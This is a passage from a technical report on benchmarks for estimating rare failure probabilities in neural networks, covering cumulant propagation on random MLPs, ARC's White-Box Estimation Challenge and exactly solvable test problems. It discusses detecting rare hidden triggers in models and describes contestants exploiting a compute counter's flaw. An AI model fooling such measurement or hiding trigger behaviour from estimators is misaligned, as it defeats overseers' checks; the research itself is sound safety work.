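### What to count as cost

In engineering, running the finite-element model takes far more computing time than anything else a method does. Moustapha and colleagues could therefore ignore the extra time that their surrogates need. They strictly limited the number of evaluations, allowing a method 22 to start and at most 210 more for a problem with 11 inputs.

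Wu and Hilton also counted calls to the model, but a call to a neural network can mean different things. The gradients in ITGIS and MHIS require an additional backward pass. QLD can share its calls across all 256 targets, which works out to 256 calls per target. GA-AMLS shares its activations in the same way and then uses only the end of the network. It makes as many calls as QLD, but it also evaluates the output layer about 40 million times for a target at 10⁻⁹.

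Parulekar and Liu measured both time and arithmetic operations. These are their figures for one target on the 2-layer model:

| Method | Seconds | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| QLD | 1.33 | 3.3 × 10¹² |
| ITGIS | 72 | 2.3 × 10¹³, without backward passes |
| MHIS | 132 | 6.9 × 10¹³ |
| GA-AMLS | 408 | 2.7 × 10¹⁵ |

GA-AMLS takes 3 times as long as MHIS but uses 39 times as many operations, so the choice of unit can change a comparison by more than a factor of ten. Unlike running time, operation counts don't depend on the hardware, and one contest on random networks already counts operations against its entrants. The figures for QLD and GA-AMLS leave out the shared activations, which take about 2.3 × 10¹³ operations. That number is negligible when spread over 256 targets, but for a single target the activations would take several times as many operations as the rest of QLD.

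The comparison with plain sampling also depends on the number of targets, because one ordinary sample can be used for every target at once. The operations GA-AMLS uses for one target would be enough for about 7.6 million ordinary runs of the model, far too few to measure a probability of 10⁻⁸. The operations it uses for 256 targets would be enough for nearly two billion runs, almost half of the reference sample. Those runs would measure a probability of 10⁻⁸ to within about 23%, much better than GA-AMLS typically does. GA-AMLS is therefore suited to a short list of outputs, and a benchmark with hundreds of targets per distribution can make it look more efficient than it is.

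### Which practices carry over

| Engineering practice | For language models | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Same problems and random seeds for all methods | unchanged | doesn't depend on the type of input |
| Repeated runs | unchanged | single runs can mislead, especially for search methods |
| Results for each problem as well as overall | unchanged | a few targets can dominate an average |
| Inaccurate runs placed last when ranking by cost | unchanged, but with a limit on the ratio of probabilities | also deals with zero estimates |
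| Reference by plain sampling, accurate to 1% | needs a change | out of reach for the rarest targets, so each reference needs an error estimate |
| Cost in evaluations of g | needs a change | calls differ in cost, and several targets can share them |
| Blind tests | needs a change | many methods need the model's weights |
| Error in β | fails | hides errors of a factor of ten |
| Reference from a faster method | fails | no fast method for token inputs is reliable enough yet |

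An artificial problem with an exactly computable answer would remove the need for a sampled reference, but the other changes would still apply.

Language model researchers have not yet repeated runs of the methods for which repetition would help most. When Parulekar and Liu repeated QLD and GA-AMLS, differences between runs explained at most 1.2% of the variance of the errors, so a single run is enough to score these two methods. They didn't repeat ITGIS and MHIS, whose results depend on whether a run happens to find a failing input. A benchmark should also report how often such methods return zero.

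Blind tests are harder to transfer to language models. In 2019 the Dutch research organisation TNO held a contest with 27 problems in which nine research groups could send inputs to a server and receive only the values of the limit-state function g. The method that Moustapha and colleagues entered was the most accurate and the most efficient on 24 of them. ITGIS, MHIS, QLD and GA-AMLS all need gradients or activations, so they could not be tested through a server that returned only a language model's outputs. If the organisers published the model and kept the reference probabilities secret, anyone with enough computing power could reproduce those probabilities by plain sampling. The organisers would have to run the entries themselves, under a fixed budget.

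## What do random networks with Gaussian inputs test?

A neural network with random weights is a compromise between the engineers' textbook functions and a language model. It has hundreds of thousands of weights and no simple formula, but its inputs can be independent Gaussians, and running it takes little computation. ARC used such networks for the main artificial neural benchmark so far, first in a paper and then in a public contest with more than $150,000 in prizes.

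### A limit-state function made of random weights

The networks are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which repeat two operations. They multiply a vector by a matrix of weights, then replace every negative entry with zero. The replacement is called ReLU, with ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, write a network with L hidden layers as

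M(x) = W_{L+1} · ReLU(W_L · … ReLU(W₁ · x) …).

Every layer has width n, and the input x consists of n independent standard normal variables. The researchers draw each weight from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2/n. An estimator receives the weights of one network and must estimate that network's average output over random inputs.

To create a rare event, they replace the last ReLU with a threshold function that outputs 1 if its input z exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. A neuron's average output is then the probability P(z > 3). In engineering terms, g(x) = 3 − z(x) is a continuous limit-state function in standard normal space.

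Neurons in the same network have very different probabilities of exceeding the threshold. In a wide network with three ReLU layers before the threshold, z has a standard deviation of about 0.9 over random inputs. Its mean depends on the weights and is typically about 1.1 above or below zero. If z is roughly Gaussian, a neuron with a mean of 0 exceeds 3 with probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴, and one with a mean of −1.1 with probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁶.

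Reference values also take little compute to estimate. One run of a network with width 256 and four layers takes about half a million arithmetic operations, several hundred times fewer than a run of the 2-layer transformer in the language model benchmark. For their main tests, Wu and colleagues could therefore draw 2³⁴ samples per network, or about 17 billion, which is enough to measure a probability of 10⁻⁸ to within 8%.

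### Cumulant propagation, layer by layer

The method in the paper starts from the distribution of the inputs and calculates approximately how each layer changes it, without running the network on any input. This makes the method a form of mechanistic estimation.

It describes each distribution by its cumulants. The first cumulant of a variable z is its mean μ, the second is its variance, and the third is the average of (z − μ)³, which measures asymmetry. Groups of variables have joint cumulants, such as the covariance of a pair. For a Gaussian, all cumulants from the third upwards are zero, so these higher cumulants measure how far a distribution is from Gaussian.

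The second-order version tracks only the vector of means μ and the covariance matrix Σ:

1. Start with μ = 0 and Σ equal to the identity matrix, which describes the inputs exactly.
2. At a weight matrix W, replace μ by Wμ and Σ by WΣWᵀ. This is also exact.
3. At a ReLU, treat each entry as a Gaussian with mean μ_i and standard deviation σ_i. Its new mean is μ_i · Φ(μ_i/σ_i) + σ_i · φ(μ_i/σ_i), where φ is the standard normal density, and a similar formula gives its new variance. Multiply the covariance of entries i and j by Φ(μ_i/σ_i) · Φ(μ_j/σ_j), the product of their chances of being positive.
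4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the output.

In the first layer, each entry has a mean of 0 and a variance of about 2. After the ReLU, its mean is 0.56 and its variance is 0.68. An entry in the next layer is a weighted sum of these, so its mean depends on its weights and is typically about 0.8 above or below zero.

In the first layer, the means and variances from step 3 are exact, and only the product rule for covariances is an approximation. From the second layer on, the entries are no longer exactly Gaussian, so the means and variances become approximate too. After the first ReLU, each entry is zero for half of all inputs, so its distribution is far from Gaussian. But each entry in the next layer is a randomly weighted sum of 256 such numbers, which is nearly Gaussian by the central limit theorem. The remaining difference shrinks as the network gets wider.

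Higher-order versions track part of that difference. The third-order version also needs the joint third cumulants of all triples of neurons, a table with about 17 million (256³) entries. Wu and colleagues found a compressed form of this table that reduces the computation by a factor proportional to n. They also found that widening the network reduced the error only when cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once were treated more carefully than the others.

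With maximum order K, the mean squared error falls as 1/nᴷ. For networks of fixed depth, Wu and colleagues prove that their best version needs about 1/n of the computation that plain sampling needs to reach the same small error. The proof covers networks with polynomial activations, but the experiments used ReLU. At width 256, the best versions had a squared error around 1,000 times smaller than sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller with four. With eight layers, the fourth-order version did worse than sampling.

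The method becomes less accurate as networks get deeper, whereas plain sampling does not. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the method's error grows in proportion to (L/n)ᴷ, which roughly agrees with their measurements. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but in actual running time the method often did worse than sampling because its code was not optimised.

### The rare-event test

At a threshold, the second-order method would return the Gaussian tail probability Φ(−t), where t is the distance from the mean to the threshold in standard deviations. The third cumulant adds a correction, whose leading term is

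P(z > 3) ≈ Φ(−t) + (γ/6) · (t² − 1) · φ(t),

where γ is the skewness, the third cumulant divided by the cube of the standard deviation. A skewness of 0.1 is hardly visible in a histogram. At t = 2 it raises the probability by 12%, but at t = 4 it doubles it. The formula also shows how the method can fail, because a skewness of −0.1 at t = 4 gives a slightly negative probability.

Wu and colleagues tested networks of width 256, with three ReLU layers followed by the threshold, using 205 random seeds. They gave the third-order method about as many arithmetic operations as plain sampling uses for N = 5,695 samples. They grouped the true probabilities by order of magnitude and, within each group, divided the root mean squared error by the root mean squared probability. By this measure, always guessing zero has an error of 100%.

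Plain sampling does worse than guessing zero once the probability falls below 1/N, here 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. The third-order method still had an error of less than 30% at probabilities 100 times lower. It remained better than every baseline until the probability fell to about 2 × 10⁻⁸, nearly 10,000 times lower than 1/N. For rarer events, no method was much better than guessing zero.

Two of the baselines show where cumulant propagation's advantage came from. One estimated the mean and variance of z from samples and assumed a Gaussian tail, much like GLD, the bell-curve method for the logit margin. The other also estimated the third cumulant from samples and used it as cumulant propagation does. This second baseline beat the first, and cumulant propagation beat both. So skewness matters in the tail, and calculating it from the weights was more accurate than estimating it from a few thousand samples.

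The comparison doesn't include any of the engineers' methods, although this problem suits them unusually well. The inputs are Gaussian, and g is continuous, so a small step in x changes it only a little. Beck and Zuev's estimate that subset simulation needs 800 times fewer samples than plain sampling at 10⁻⁶ would imply an error of about 50% with 5,695 runs. That error is larger than cumulant propagation's near that probability, but it should grow only slowly as events get rarer, so subset simulation might be more accurate in the far tail. However, it must be repeated for each neuron, while one pass of cumulant propagation covers all 256.

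### Why ARC starts with untrained networks

ARC wants estimates for trained models, where a rare output could be a catastrophe. In the plan Winer (2026) describes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, researchers would monitor a model's training, detect structure as it forms, and pass this information to a mechanistic estimator as advice. The estimator would then give the probability of catastrophic failure under a given input distribution, and further training would reduce that probability, all without a single example of the failure. The plan relies on the matching sampling principle, a conjecture in *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) that some mechanistic estimator can always do at least as well as sampling.

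*Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), compares this plan to a proof by induction. Every network starts with random weights, so a method for random networks is the base case. The inductive step would be a way to update the estimator after each step of training. Random networks are also the simplest, and ARC considers it difficult to produce good mechanistic estimates for even tiny trained networks.

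This is a good reason to study random networks first, but solving the base case gives little evidence about how hard the inductive step will be. The same post gives a reason to expect that step to be hard. The current method starts from Gaussian approximations and tracks the lowest-order deviations from them. Training can make a few particular higher-order deviations much more important, and the method would then need advice about which ones to track.

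An example shows how much it could miss. Suppose a neuron's input z has a mean of −1.6 and a standard deviation of 0.89, so that it exceeds 3 with a probability of about 10⁻⁷, and training then adds the term 30 · ReLU(x₁ − 4.5) to z. This term is zero unless the first input, x₁, is above 4.5, which happens about three times in a million. In about half of those cases the term pushes z over 3, so the true probability rises to nearly 2 × 10⁻⁶, some 15 times its earlier value. The mean and variance of z hardly change, and its skewness changes by only 0.006, so the estimate from the formula with the third cumulant rises by only about 15%. Random weights almost never produce a term like this, but training might if the model learns to respond to a rare input.

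In a small experiment, Wu and colleagues also trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, using cumulant propagation instead of samples to estimate the training error. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest the estimates may have become less reliable as the weights moved away from their random starting values.

### A contest with metered computation

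In May 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and AIcrowd, a company that runs machine learning competitions, opened the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge. "White-box" means that entrants can see the weights. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* allows any method, including sampling, although ARC strongly expected the best methods not to use sampling.

AIcrowd describes the task. An entry is a program that reads the weights of a random ReLU network and returns the average activation of every neuron. Only the last layer counts towards the score:

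score = mean squared error × max(c, computation used / budget).

A lower score is better. The constant c limits the reward for using very little computation. It was 0.5 in the original rules and 0.1 in Phase 2, according to a participant.

The contest therefore doesn't test rare events. An average over all inputs depends mostly on ordinary ones, so an entry can estimate it well without any information about the tail. For example, a sample of 66,000 inputs would contain on average only 0.07 examples of an event with a probability of 10⁻⁶, yet an entry that ran the network on that sample could estimate the mean activation very accurately.

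The budget limits arithmetic operations instead of running time. Entrants calculate with a Python library called flopscope, which counts the operations. If an entry exceeds the budget or crashes on a network, the organisers score it as if it had predicted zero for every neuron. Each team selects one entry before the final deadline. The organisers then run it on new networks generated from a secret random seed, and only this private run decides the prizes for the best score.

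Some of the problems these rules address appeared during Phase 1. *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, a post in the contest forum, describes an entry that used exactly the same amount of computation on every private network but varying amounts on the public ones. The participant who wrote the post suspected that the entry was tailored to the public networks. *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, by another participant (jamesrahenry, 2026), reports that the organisers' final rescoring removed two entries at the top of the public leaderboard, whose accuracy no published method could explain. It also describes a flaw that made the counter record only about half the computation used by one kind of multiplication. The entrant who had used this flaw disclosed doing so and didn't select that entry.

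ARC warned from the start that entrants could hack the counter. In Phase 1, entrants could use software other than flopscope, but the time it took to run counted against them. For Phase 2, AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) required all computation to go through flopscope and allowed only 0.4 seconds per network for bookkeeping.

### How the shape of the network favours a method

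The organisers changed the networks twice. The table lists the sizes and budgets from AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) and the Phase 2 announcement, along with two quantities derived from them.

| | Warm-up | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width n | 256 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Hidden layers L | 8 | 32 | 16 |
| Budget in operations | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ | 2.7 × 10¹¹ | 2.2 × 10¹² |
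| Plain samples the budget allows | about 65,000 | about 65,000 | about 65,000 |
| (L/n)³ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻³ | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |

Plain sampling gets the same number of samples each time. But if the error of third-order cumulant propagation grows as (L/n)³, its size relative to the output variance is 64 times as large in Phase 1 as in the warm-up, and 512 times as large in Phase 1 as in Phase 2. The organisers' choice of network shape could therefore decide which kind of method wins.

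AIcrowd confirmed that variants of sampling did best in Phase 1. The public scores in the next table come from participants' write-ups. The first is from *Variance reduction beats closure refinement*, and the second is from *Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi*. The other figures are from skye_nygaard (2026), *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, and from jamesrahenry's update.

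| Phase 1 method | Score |
|---|---|
| Second-order cumulant propagation, the organisers' example | 6.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Team Puffi's extension of cumulant propagation | 1.65 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Plain sampling | 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| skye_nygaard's fixed directions | 1.55 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Team Puffi's fixed directions with an analytic correction | 9.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Highest-ranked entry after the rescoring, method unpublished | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ |

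The compute budget also affects the outcome. jamesrahenry gave plain sampling and an analytic method the same budget, enough for only 512 samples at width 256, and the two were about equally accurate at 32 layers. A larger budget reduces the error of sampling but not that of an analytic method with a fixed order.

### Directions instead of random inputs

The fixed directions exploit two properties of the benchmark. A vector of independent standard normal variables is equally likely to point in any direction, and its length R is independent of its direction U. The networks also have no bias terms, which are constants that many networks add before each ReLU. Without them, doubling the input doubles the output. Together these properties give

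E[M(X)] = E[R] · E[M(U)].

For 256 inputs, E[R] is about 15.98, so an entrant only has to average the network's output over directions.

Well-chosen directions do this better than random ones. On a circle, for example, the directions right, up, left and down give the exact average of x², which is 1/2, while four random directions usually don't. For x⁴, these evenly spaced directions give 1/2 instead of the correct 3/8. In 256 dimensions, several entrants used a set of 66,048 directions that gives the exact average of every polynomial up to degree 5. The set consists of 129 groups of 256 mutually perpendicular directions, together with their opposites. Any two directions from different groups meet at an angle of about 86 or 94 degrees.

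skye_nygaard calls this set "static, network-independent". The program still has to run the network on it, but choosing the directions requires no knowledge of the weights. jamesrahenry counted four entrants or teams that had independently built the complete set. In Team Puffi's measurements, it reduced the squared error about threefold compared with random inputs. The participant kaileh57 even proved that, averaged over extremely wide random networks of this depth, no fixed set of that size with nonnegative weights can do noticeably better. The highest-ranked entry had about a fifth of the squared error of these methods, so jamesrahenry suspects that it adapts its directions or their weights to each network.

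These entries solve the task legitimately, and engineers separate length and direction in the same way in directional sampling. But the approach depends on the Gaussian inputs, since token sequences have no directions that a rotation could exchange. If the network had bias terms, its output would also no longer be proportional to the length of the input. The approach would help much less with rare events, because a set of directions that averages polynomials correctly may still contain no failing input.

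Some entrants also exploited the similarity between random networks of the same shape. *A technique census of Phase 1* reports that multiplying the output of second-order cumulant propagation by 0.992 reduced its squared error about threefold. At this depth, that made it as accurate as the third-order method with about 1/500 of the computation. No one had derived the constant from theory. It works on new networks because the organisers draw them from the same distribution, and there is little reason to expect it to work on a trained network.

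### What the wider networks showed

For Phase 2, the organisers made the networks wider and shallower, which they said was meant to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. Entries closed on 17 October 2026, and the winners were due to be announced on 15 November, according to a participant's post. The detailed figures below are from the public leaderboard in September, so the private run could change the ranking. They were reported in *Everything we tried* by the one-person team 504aldo, which was then in about tenth place.

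| Phase 2 method | Mean squared error | Share of budget | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 100% | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Second-order cumulant propagation, the organisers' example | 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4%, charged as 10% | 3.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 504aldo's third-order method | 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 25% | 5.4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Leading entry | 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 16% | 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ |

By these figures, the third-order method scored about 200 times better than plain sampling. The best documented sampling variant in Phase 1 was about seven times better than plain sampling, and the same improvement in Phase 2 would still leave sampling about 30 times behind 504aldo's entry. Cumulant methods went from losing clearly to winning by a wide margin after the width and depth of the networks changed.

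The change in shape wasn't enough by itself, because the third-order algorithm from ARC's paper would have needed 3.7 times the budget, and the organisers would have scored it as if it had predicted zero. 504aldo reduced the computation by storing the third cumulants as a sum of contributions from different layers and compressing the older ones. 504aldo then halved the error by estimating some of the fourth cumulants from the covariances, using one constant per layer fitted on eight public networks. Another participant found that a similar relation nearly disappeared in the deeper layers of a different implementation. 504aldo replied that the two had measured different quantities, and cited the smaller final error as the evidence for the approximation.

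Many later improvements came from using less compute rather than from better estimates. The squared error levelled off at about 2.1 × 10⁻⁸, while the score continued to improve from 1.06 × 10⁻⁸ to 5.4 × 10⁻⁹. Much of the reduction in compute came from multiplying matrices with fewer operations, which the organisers explicitly permitted. Because the contest multiplies error by compute, this kind of work improves the score even when it reveals nothing new about the network. ARC offered a separate prize for the best algorithmic idea, and its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* say that methods relying heavily on sampling, fitted constants or performance tuning are of less interest.

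### Between a formula and a language model

Unlike textbook limit states, random networks test whether a method can use a function's many layers of weights to estimate the probability of failure without ever finding a failing input. The rare-event test shows that this can work, at least down to probabilities of about 10⁻⁸. Organisers can also generate as many networks as they like, so they can keep the final test secret and still measure its reference values accurately.

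But the inputs are still as convenient as in engineering, and the methods depend on this to different degrees. The fixed directions need the symmetry of the Gaussian distribution. Cumulant propagation needs only the cumulants of the inputs, which one can calculate for independent tokens by summing over the vocabulary. With tokens as inputs, however, the first layer would no longer be exactly Gaussian, and a transformer also multiplies activations by each other, which the networks in the benchmark never do. Whether cumulant propagation would stay accurate is an open question that neither the paper nor the contest addresses.

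Every test uses random weights, so a method that succeeds can handle the combined effect of many small, unrelated influences. A random network is very unlikely to contain an all-or-nothing trigger like the three-token phrase, so an estimator could win the contest and still miss every such trigger. To detect that weakness, a benchmark needs networks built to contain a rare behaviour whose probability the organisers know.

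## Which discrete and neural problems have exactly known answers?

A benchmark's builders can know a failure probability exactly if they test every possible input, work out the answer with a short calculation, or write the network themselves. Each approach gives up a feature of real language models, such as their large vocabulary, trained weights or size.

### Testing every input

If an input has four positions and each can hold one of 256 tokens, there are 256⁴ = 2³² possible sequences, the same as the number of random inputs in Wu and Hilton's reference sample. Running the model once on every sequence would therefore take no more runs than that sample and would eliminate sampling error. If the model outputs a particular token for 43 of the sequences and all sequences are equally likely, that token's probability is 43/2³², or about 1.0 × 10⁻⁸. The only remaining uncertainty is in near-ties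 between logits, which rounding may decide differently on different hardware.

The inputs can be longer than four tokens. In the prompts made of letter and word pairs, for example, the organisers could fix everything except four words, allow 256 choices for each of those, and use the same trained transformers.

One such run can supply many test problems. The model has 48,262 possible output tokens, so two bytes are enough to record the output for each input sequence, and the full list takes up 8.6 gigabytes. The organisers can find a token's probability under a different input distribution by adding up the new probabilities of the sequences that produce it. If the new distribution makes some input tokens rare, the answers can be far below 2⁻³². The list also shows which tokens the model never outputs. The organisers could use these as targets to test whether a method that works on activations,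 such as GA-AMLS, gives positive probabilities to impossible outputs.

The drawback is that a search is easier with so few tokens. A sequence has 1,020 neighbours that differ in one position, compared with about 1.25 million for a sequence of 26 tokens from the full vocabulary. An importance sampler has to learn 256 probabilities per position instead of 48,262. Good results on this problem would therefore be weak evidence that a search method can cope with a full vocabulary.

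Some published networks are small enough to run on every possible input. One of Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* is a trained network that reads 10 tokens from a vocabulary of 10 symbols and predicts how many different symbols they contain. It has 10¹⁰ possible inputs, only 2.3 times as many as Wu and Hilton's sample. If the network were always right, it would output "1" with probability 10/10¹⁰ = 10⁻⁹ and "2" with probability 45 · (2¹⁰ − 2)/10¹⁰ = 4.6 × 10⁻⁶. It may well be wrong on such unusual sequences, so finding the true probabilities would require running all 10¹⁰ inputs.

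### Half-spaces, a classical engineering problem

Hilton, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, study several counting problems that have the form

M(c, x) = F(c₁, x) · F(c₂, x) · … · F(c_k, x).

In the simplest cases, each factor is 1 if the input x meets the condition c_i and 0 if it doesn't. The average of M over random inputs is then the probability that a random input meets all k conditions. The researchers also draw the conditions at random, so nothing in these problems comes from training.

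In the half-space problem, x is a vector of n independent standard normal variables, each c_i is a vector, and the condition is c_i·x ≥ 0. Engineers would call this a parallel system, which fails only if all its components fail. Each component has the linear limit-state function −c_i·x, and the system has

g(x) = max(−c_i·x), where the maximum runs over all k components.

In a typical engineering problem, each component's boundary lies away from the origin. Here every boundary passes through the origin, so the origin is the nearest failing point and β = 0. The first-order estimate is therefore Φ(0) = 0.5 for any number of components, but the exact probability for 20 perpendicular vectors is 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million.

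A few arrangements have simple exact answers. The table shows three of them for k = 10.

| Arrangement of the ten vectors | Exact probability |
|---|---|
| All at 60 degrees to each other | 1/11 = 0.091 |
| All perpendicular | 2⁻¹⁰ = 9.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| A chain, with neighbours at 120 degrees and all other pairs perpendicular | 1/11! = 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ |

These numbers can be derived using 11 independent Gaussian variables. The event in the first row is equivalent to one particular variable being the smallest, and the event in the last row is equivalent to all 11 being in increasing order. Each condition has probability one half in all three arrangements, so an estimator that treats the conditions as independent gives 2⁻¹⁰ for each arrangement, which is about 39,000 times too high for the chain.

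In general, the exact answer is hard to compute. Wu (2025), in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, explains that an exact method exists for three dimensions. The failing directions then form a polygon on the surface of a sphere, and Girard's theorem gives its area from its angles. If the polygon has N corners with angles a₁, …, a_N in radians, the probability is

[a₁ + … + a_N − (N − 2)π]/(4π).

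For more dimensions, Wu uses an approximation that applies one condition at a time and treats the remaining inputs as Gaussian after each step. With two vectors at 120 degrees, this method gives 0.166, close to the exact 1/6. With two vectors in opposite directions, the probability that both conditions hold is zero, but the method gives 0.046. Wu notes that the estimate is always positive, even for impossible events, and depends on the order in which the conditions are applied.

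Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the probability for k vectors can be close to 2⁻ᵏ. With 20 vectors in 1,000 dimensions, it typically differs from 2⁻²⁰ by about 30%. A benchmark of this kind therefore needs 2⁻ᵏ as a baseline, because anyone can get close to the answer without looking at the vectors.

### Random 3-SAT, the discrete relative

In random 3-SAT, the inputs are coin tosses instead of Gaussians, and clauses replace the half-spaces. A clause is a condition on three variables, such as "x₁ is true or x₄ is false or x₇ is true". It fails for one of the eight combinations of its variables' values, so it holds with probability 7/8. A formula consists of k random clauses, and the problem is to find the fraction of assignments that satisfy every clause.

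For random formulas with 100 clauses, the average fraction of assignments that satisfy the formula is (7/8)¹⁰⁰ = 1.6 × 10⁻⁶. With 30 variables there are about a billion assignments, so about 1,700 satisfy the formula on average. The number for a particular formula can be quite different, but a computer can find it exactly by testing every assignment.

The number of violated clauses can serve as g. A random assignment violates 12.5 of the 100 on average, and changing one variable affects about ten clauses. This score is graded, but it has many ties because it is always a whole number. It can also mislead a search, since an assignment that violates one clause may differ from every solution in many variables. Random 3-SAT therefore has some of the difficulties of token inputs, but each variable has only two possible values.

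ARC's method for both problems builds the product one factor at a time, simplifying the result after each multiplication to keep the parts that matter most for the final average. For half-spaces, Neyman and colleagues use polynomials in x and limit their degree so that the computation takes no longer than sampling. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports that these methods match or outperform plain sampling, up to logarithmic factors, on half-spaces and 3-SAT. They do less well on the permanent of a random matrix, a similar problem in which x is a random permutation.

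### The matching sampling principle

ARC uses these problems to test the matching sampling principle. Neyman and colleagues state it for a computation M_θ(c, x), where θ stands for the network's weights, x for a random input and c for a randomly chosen question about the network. They conjecture that every architecture has an estimator G with certain guarantees. G receives the weights, the question, a tolerance ε and an explanation π of the network's structure, which may not be much longer than the weights. For any weights, there is some π with which G meets three requirements:

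- It takes no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the network.
- Its mean squared error, averaged over c, is at most ε² times the average variance of M_θ(c, x) over x. This is the error of a sample of 1/ε² inputs.
- It is mechanistic.

The random question prevents a trivial solution in which π contains the answer. A second version of the principle also requires that someone can find π in about the time it takes to train the network.

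"Mechanistic" has no formal definition. Winer explains it as never assuming that untested behaviour resembles tested behaviour. Suppose a simple argument about a network's structure suggests an average output of 0, but someone tests 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and the network returns 1 each time. Sampling would estimate the average as 1, whereas a mechanistic estimator should return 100/2ⁿ unless π explains why the other outputs are also 1.

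The principle is a weak guarantee for rare events, because an estimator can meet its error requirement by always guessing zero. As in the rare-event test on random networks, that guess has a smaller squared error than N samples once the probability falls below 1/N. With a budget of 65,536 runs, it would satisfy the requirement for every event rarer than 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, which includes all the targets in the language model benchmark. Going beyond the principle itself, Neyman and colleagues expect that an estimator that matches sampling on every network will do much better than sampling on trained networks, which have more structure to exploit.

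ARC also considered a stronger conjecture, that some mechanistic estimator always does strictly better than sampling. The squared error of sampling falls as 1/N, so its sum over all budgets, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, is infinite. The conjecture was that a mechanistic estimator could make the sum of squared errors finite, which corresponds to a logarithmic speedup. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports that ARC found estimators that achieve this for several problems, including the fraction of assignments that satisfy a random formula like those in 3-SAT.

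But an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general conjecture during a collaboration between OpenAI and ARC, and ARC verified it in the proof checker Lean. The counterexample disproves only a version in which the estimator can do no more than query a random function. Extending it to ordinary computation may require an assumption about computational hardness, but the researchers consider the main conjecture very likely false.

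The counterexample does not refute the matching sampling principle, which only requires estimators to do as well as sampling. The researchers regard it as a small setback for the principle. They had hoped to use "strictly better than sampling" as a formal substitute for "mechanistic", so that AI systems could search for suitable estimators. The substitute would have been imperfect even without the counterexample, because using well-chosen fixed inputs also often beats random sampling in this sense but is not mechanistic.

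### Counting patterns with a small automaton

Some events have exactly known probabilities even with a large vocabulary and long inputs. For example, suppose the three-token phrase can now appear anywhere in a 20-token input, with 1,000 equally likely tokens at each position. There are 10⁶⁰ possible inputs, but a program reading one from left to right only has to track how much of the phrase the latest tokens match. Such a program is a finite automaton with four states.

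If the phrase consists of three different tokens "a b c", the rules are as follows:

- Reading "a" leads to state 1 from any unfinished state.
- Reading "b" in state 1 leads to state 2.
- Reading "c" in state 2 leads to state 3, where the automaton stays.
- Any other token leads back to state 0.

Let s_j be the current probability of state j. After one more token, the new values are

s₁ = 0.001 · (s₀ + s₁ + s₂), s₂ = 0.001 · s₁, s₃ = s₃ + 0.001 · s₂,

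where the right-hand sides use the old values, and s₀ is whatever remains. Updating the probabilities step by step in this way is a simple case of dynamic programming.

| Tokens read | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 (phrase found) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 10⁻⁶ | 0 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁹ |
| 4 | 0.001 | 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 20 | 0.001 | 10⁻⁶ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ |

In this case, multiplying the 18 possible starting positions by 10⁻⁹ would give practically the same answer. That shortcut is less accurate when occurrences can overlap. Suppose an input fails if it contains five tokens in a row from the set S, whose total probability is 0.05. There are 16 starting positions, so the shortcut gives 16 · 0.05⁵ = 5.0 × 10⁻⁶, which is too high because it counts a run of six tokens twice. An automaton that tracks the length of the current run gives the exact probability, 4.77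 × 10⁻⁶.

Automata can also handle dependent tokens. If each token depends on the one before it, the state also has to include the last token, which raises the number of states from four to a few thousand. Using dependent tokens would remove one of the two main limitations Wu and Hilton see in their benchmark, which has only independent tokens.

Running the calculation backwards gives the chance of failure from each state. With five tokens left, that chance is 3 × 10⁻⁹ if none of the phrase has appeared and about 0.001 if "a b" has just appeared. As a function of the state, it is the ideal twist function ψ that twisted sequential Monte Carlo is designed to approximate. The organisers can use it to draw failing inputs directly, in proportion to their probability, and check whether a search method finds every kind.

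An automaton has no weights or activations, so it can test only methods that treat the model as a black box. To test methods that use weights or activations, the organisers have to implement the same calculation in a neural network.

### Transformers compiled from programs

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations resemble a transformer's. Some operations change the value at each position separately, as MLP layers do, while others select positions and average the values there, as attention layers do. The compiler works out every value that each variable could take, which is possible because the vocabulary and input length are finite. It translates the operations into layers and gives each variable its own dimensions in the activations.

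Their main example computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". If each of 20 tokens is "x" with probability 0.05, and failure means that at least half are "x", then failure is the ten-of-twenty event, whose exact probability is 1.1 × 10⁻⁸. The compiled network's activations have only 14 dimensions.

Parts of a compiled network only approximate the program, so its numerical outputs may be slightly off. In most failures, exactly ten tokens are "x" and the fraction is exactly one half, so a small rounding error could put all of these inputs on the wrong side of the threshold. A threshold of 0.475, halfway between the fractions for nine and ten copies, avoids this.

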